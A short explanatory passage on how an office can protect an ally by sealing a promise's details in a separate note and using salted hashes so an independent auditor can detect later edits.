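To protect the ally, the office can keep the details of the promise in a separate sealed note and put only the kind of claim, the probabilities and the dates in the main record. It can also give an independent auditor a hash of both files, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word, so the auditor can detect later edits. If each file includes a long random number, the auditor can't work out the contents by testing guesses. A court could still order the leader to open the note.
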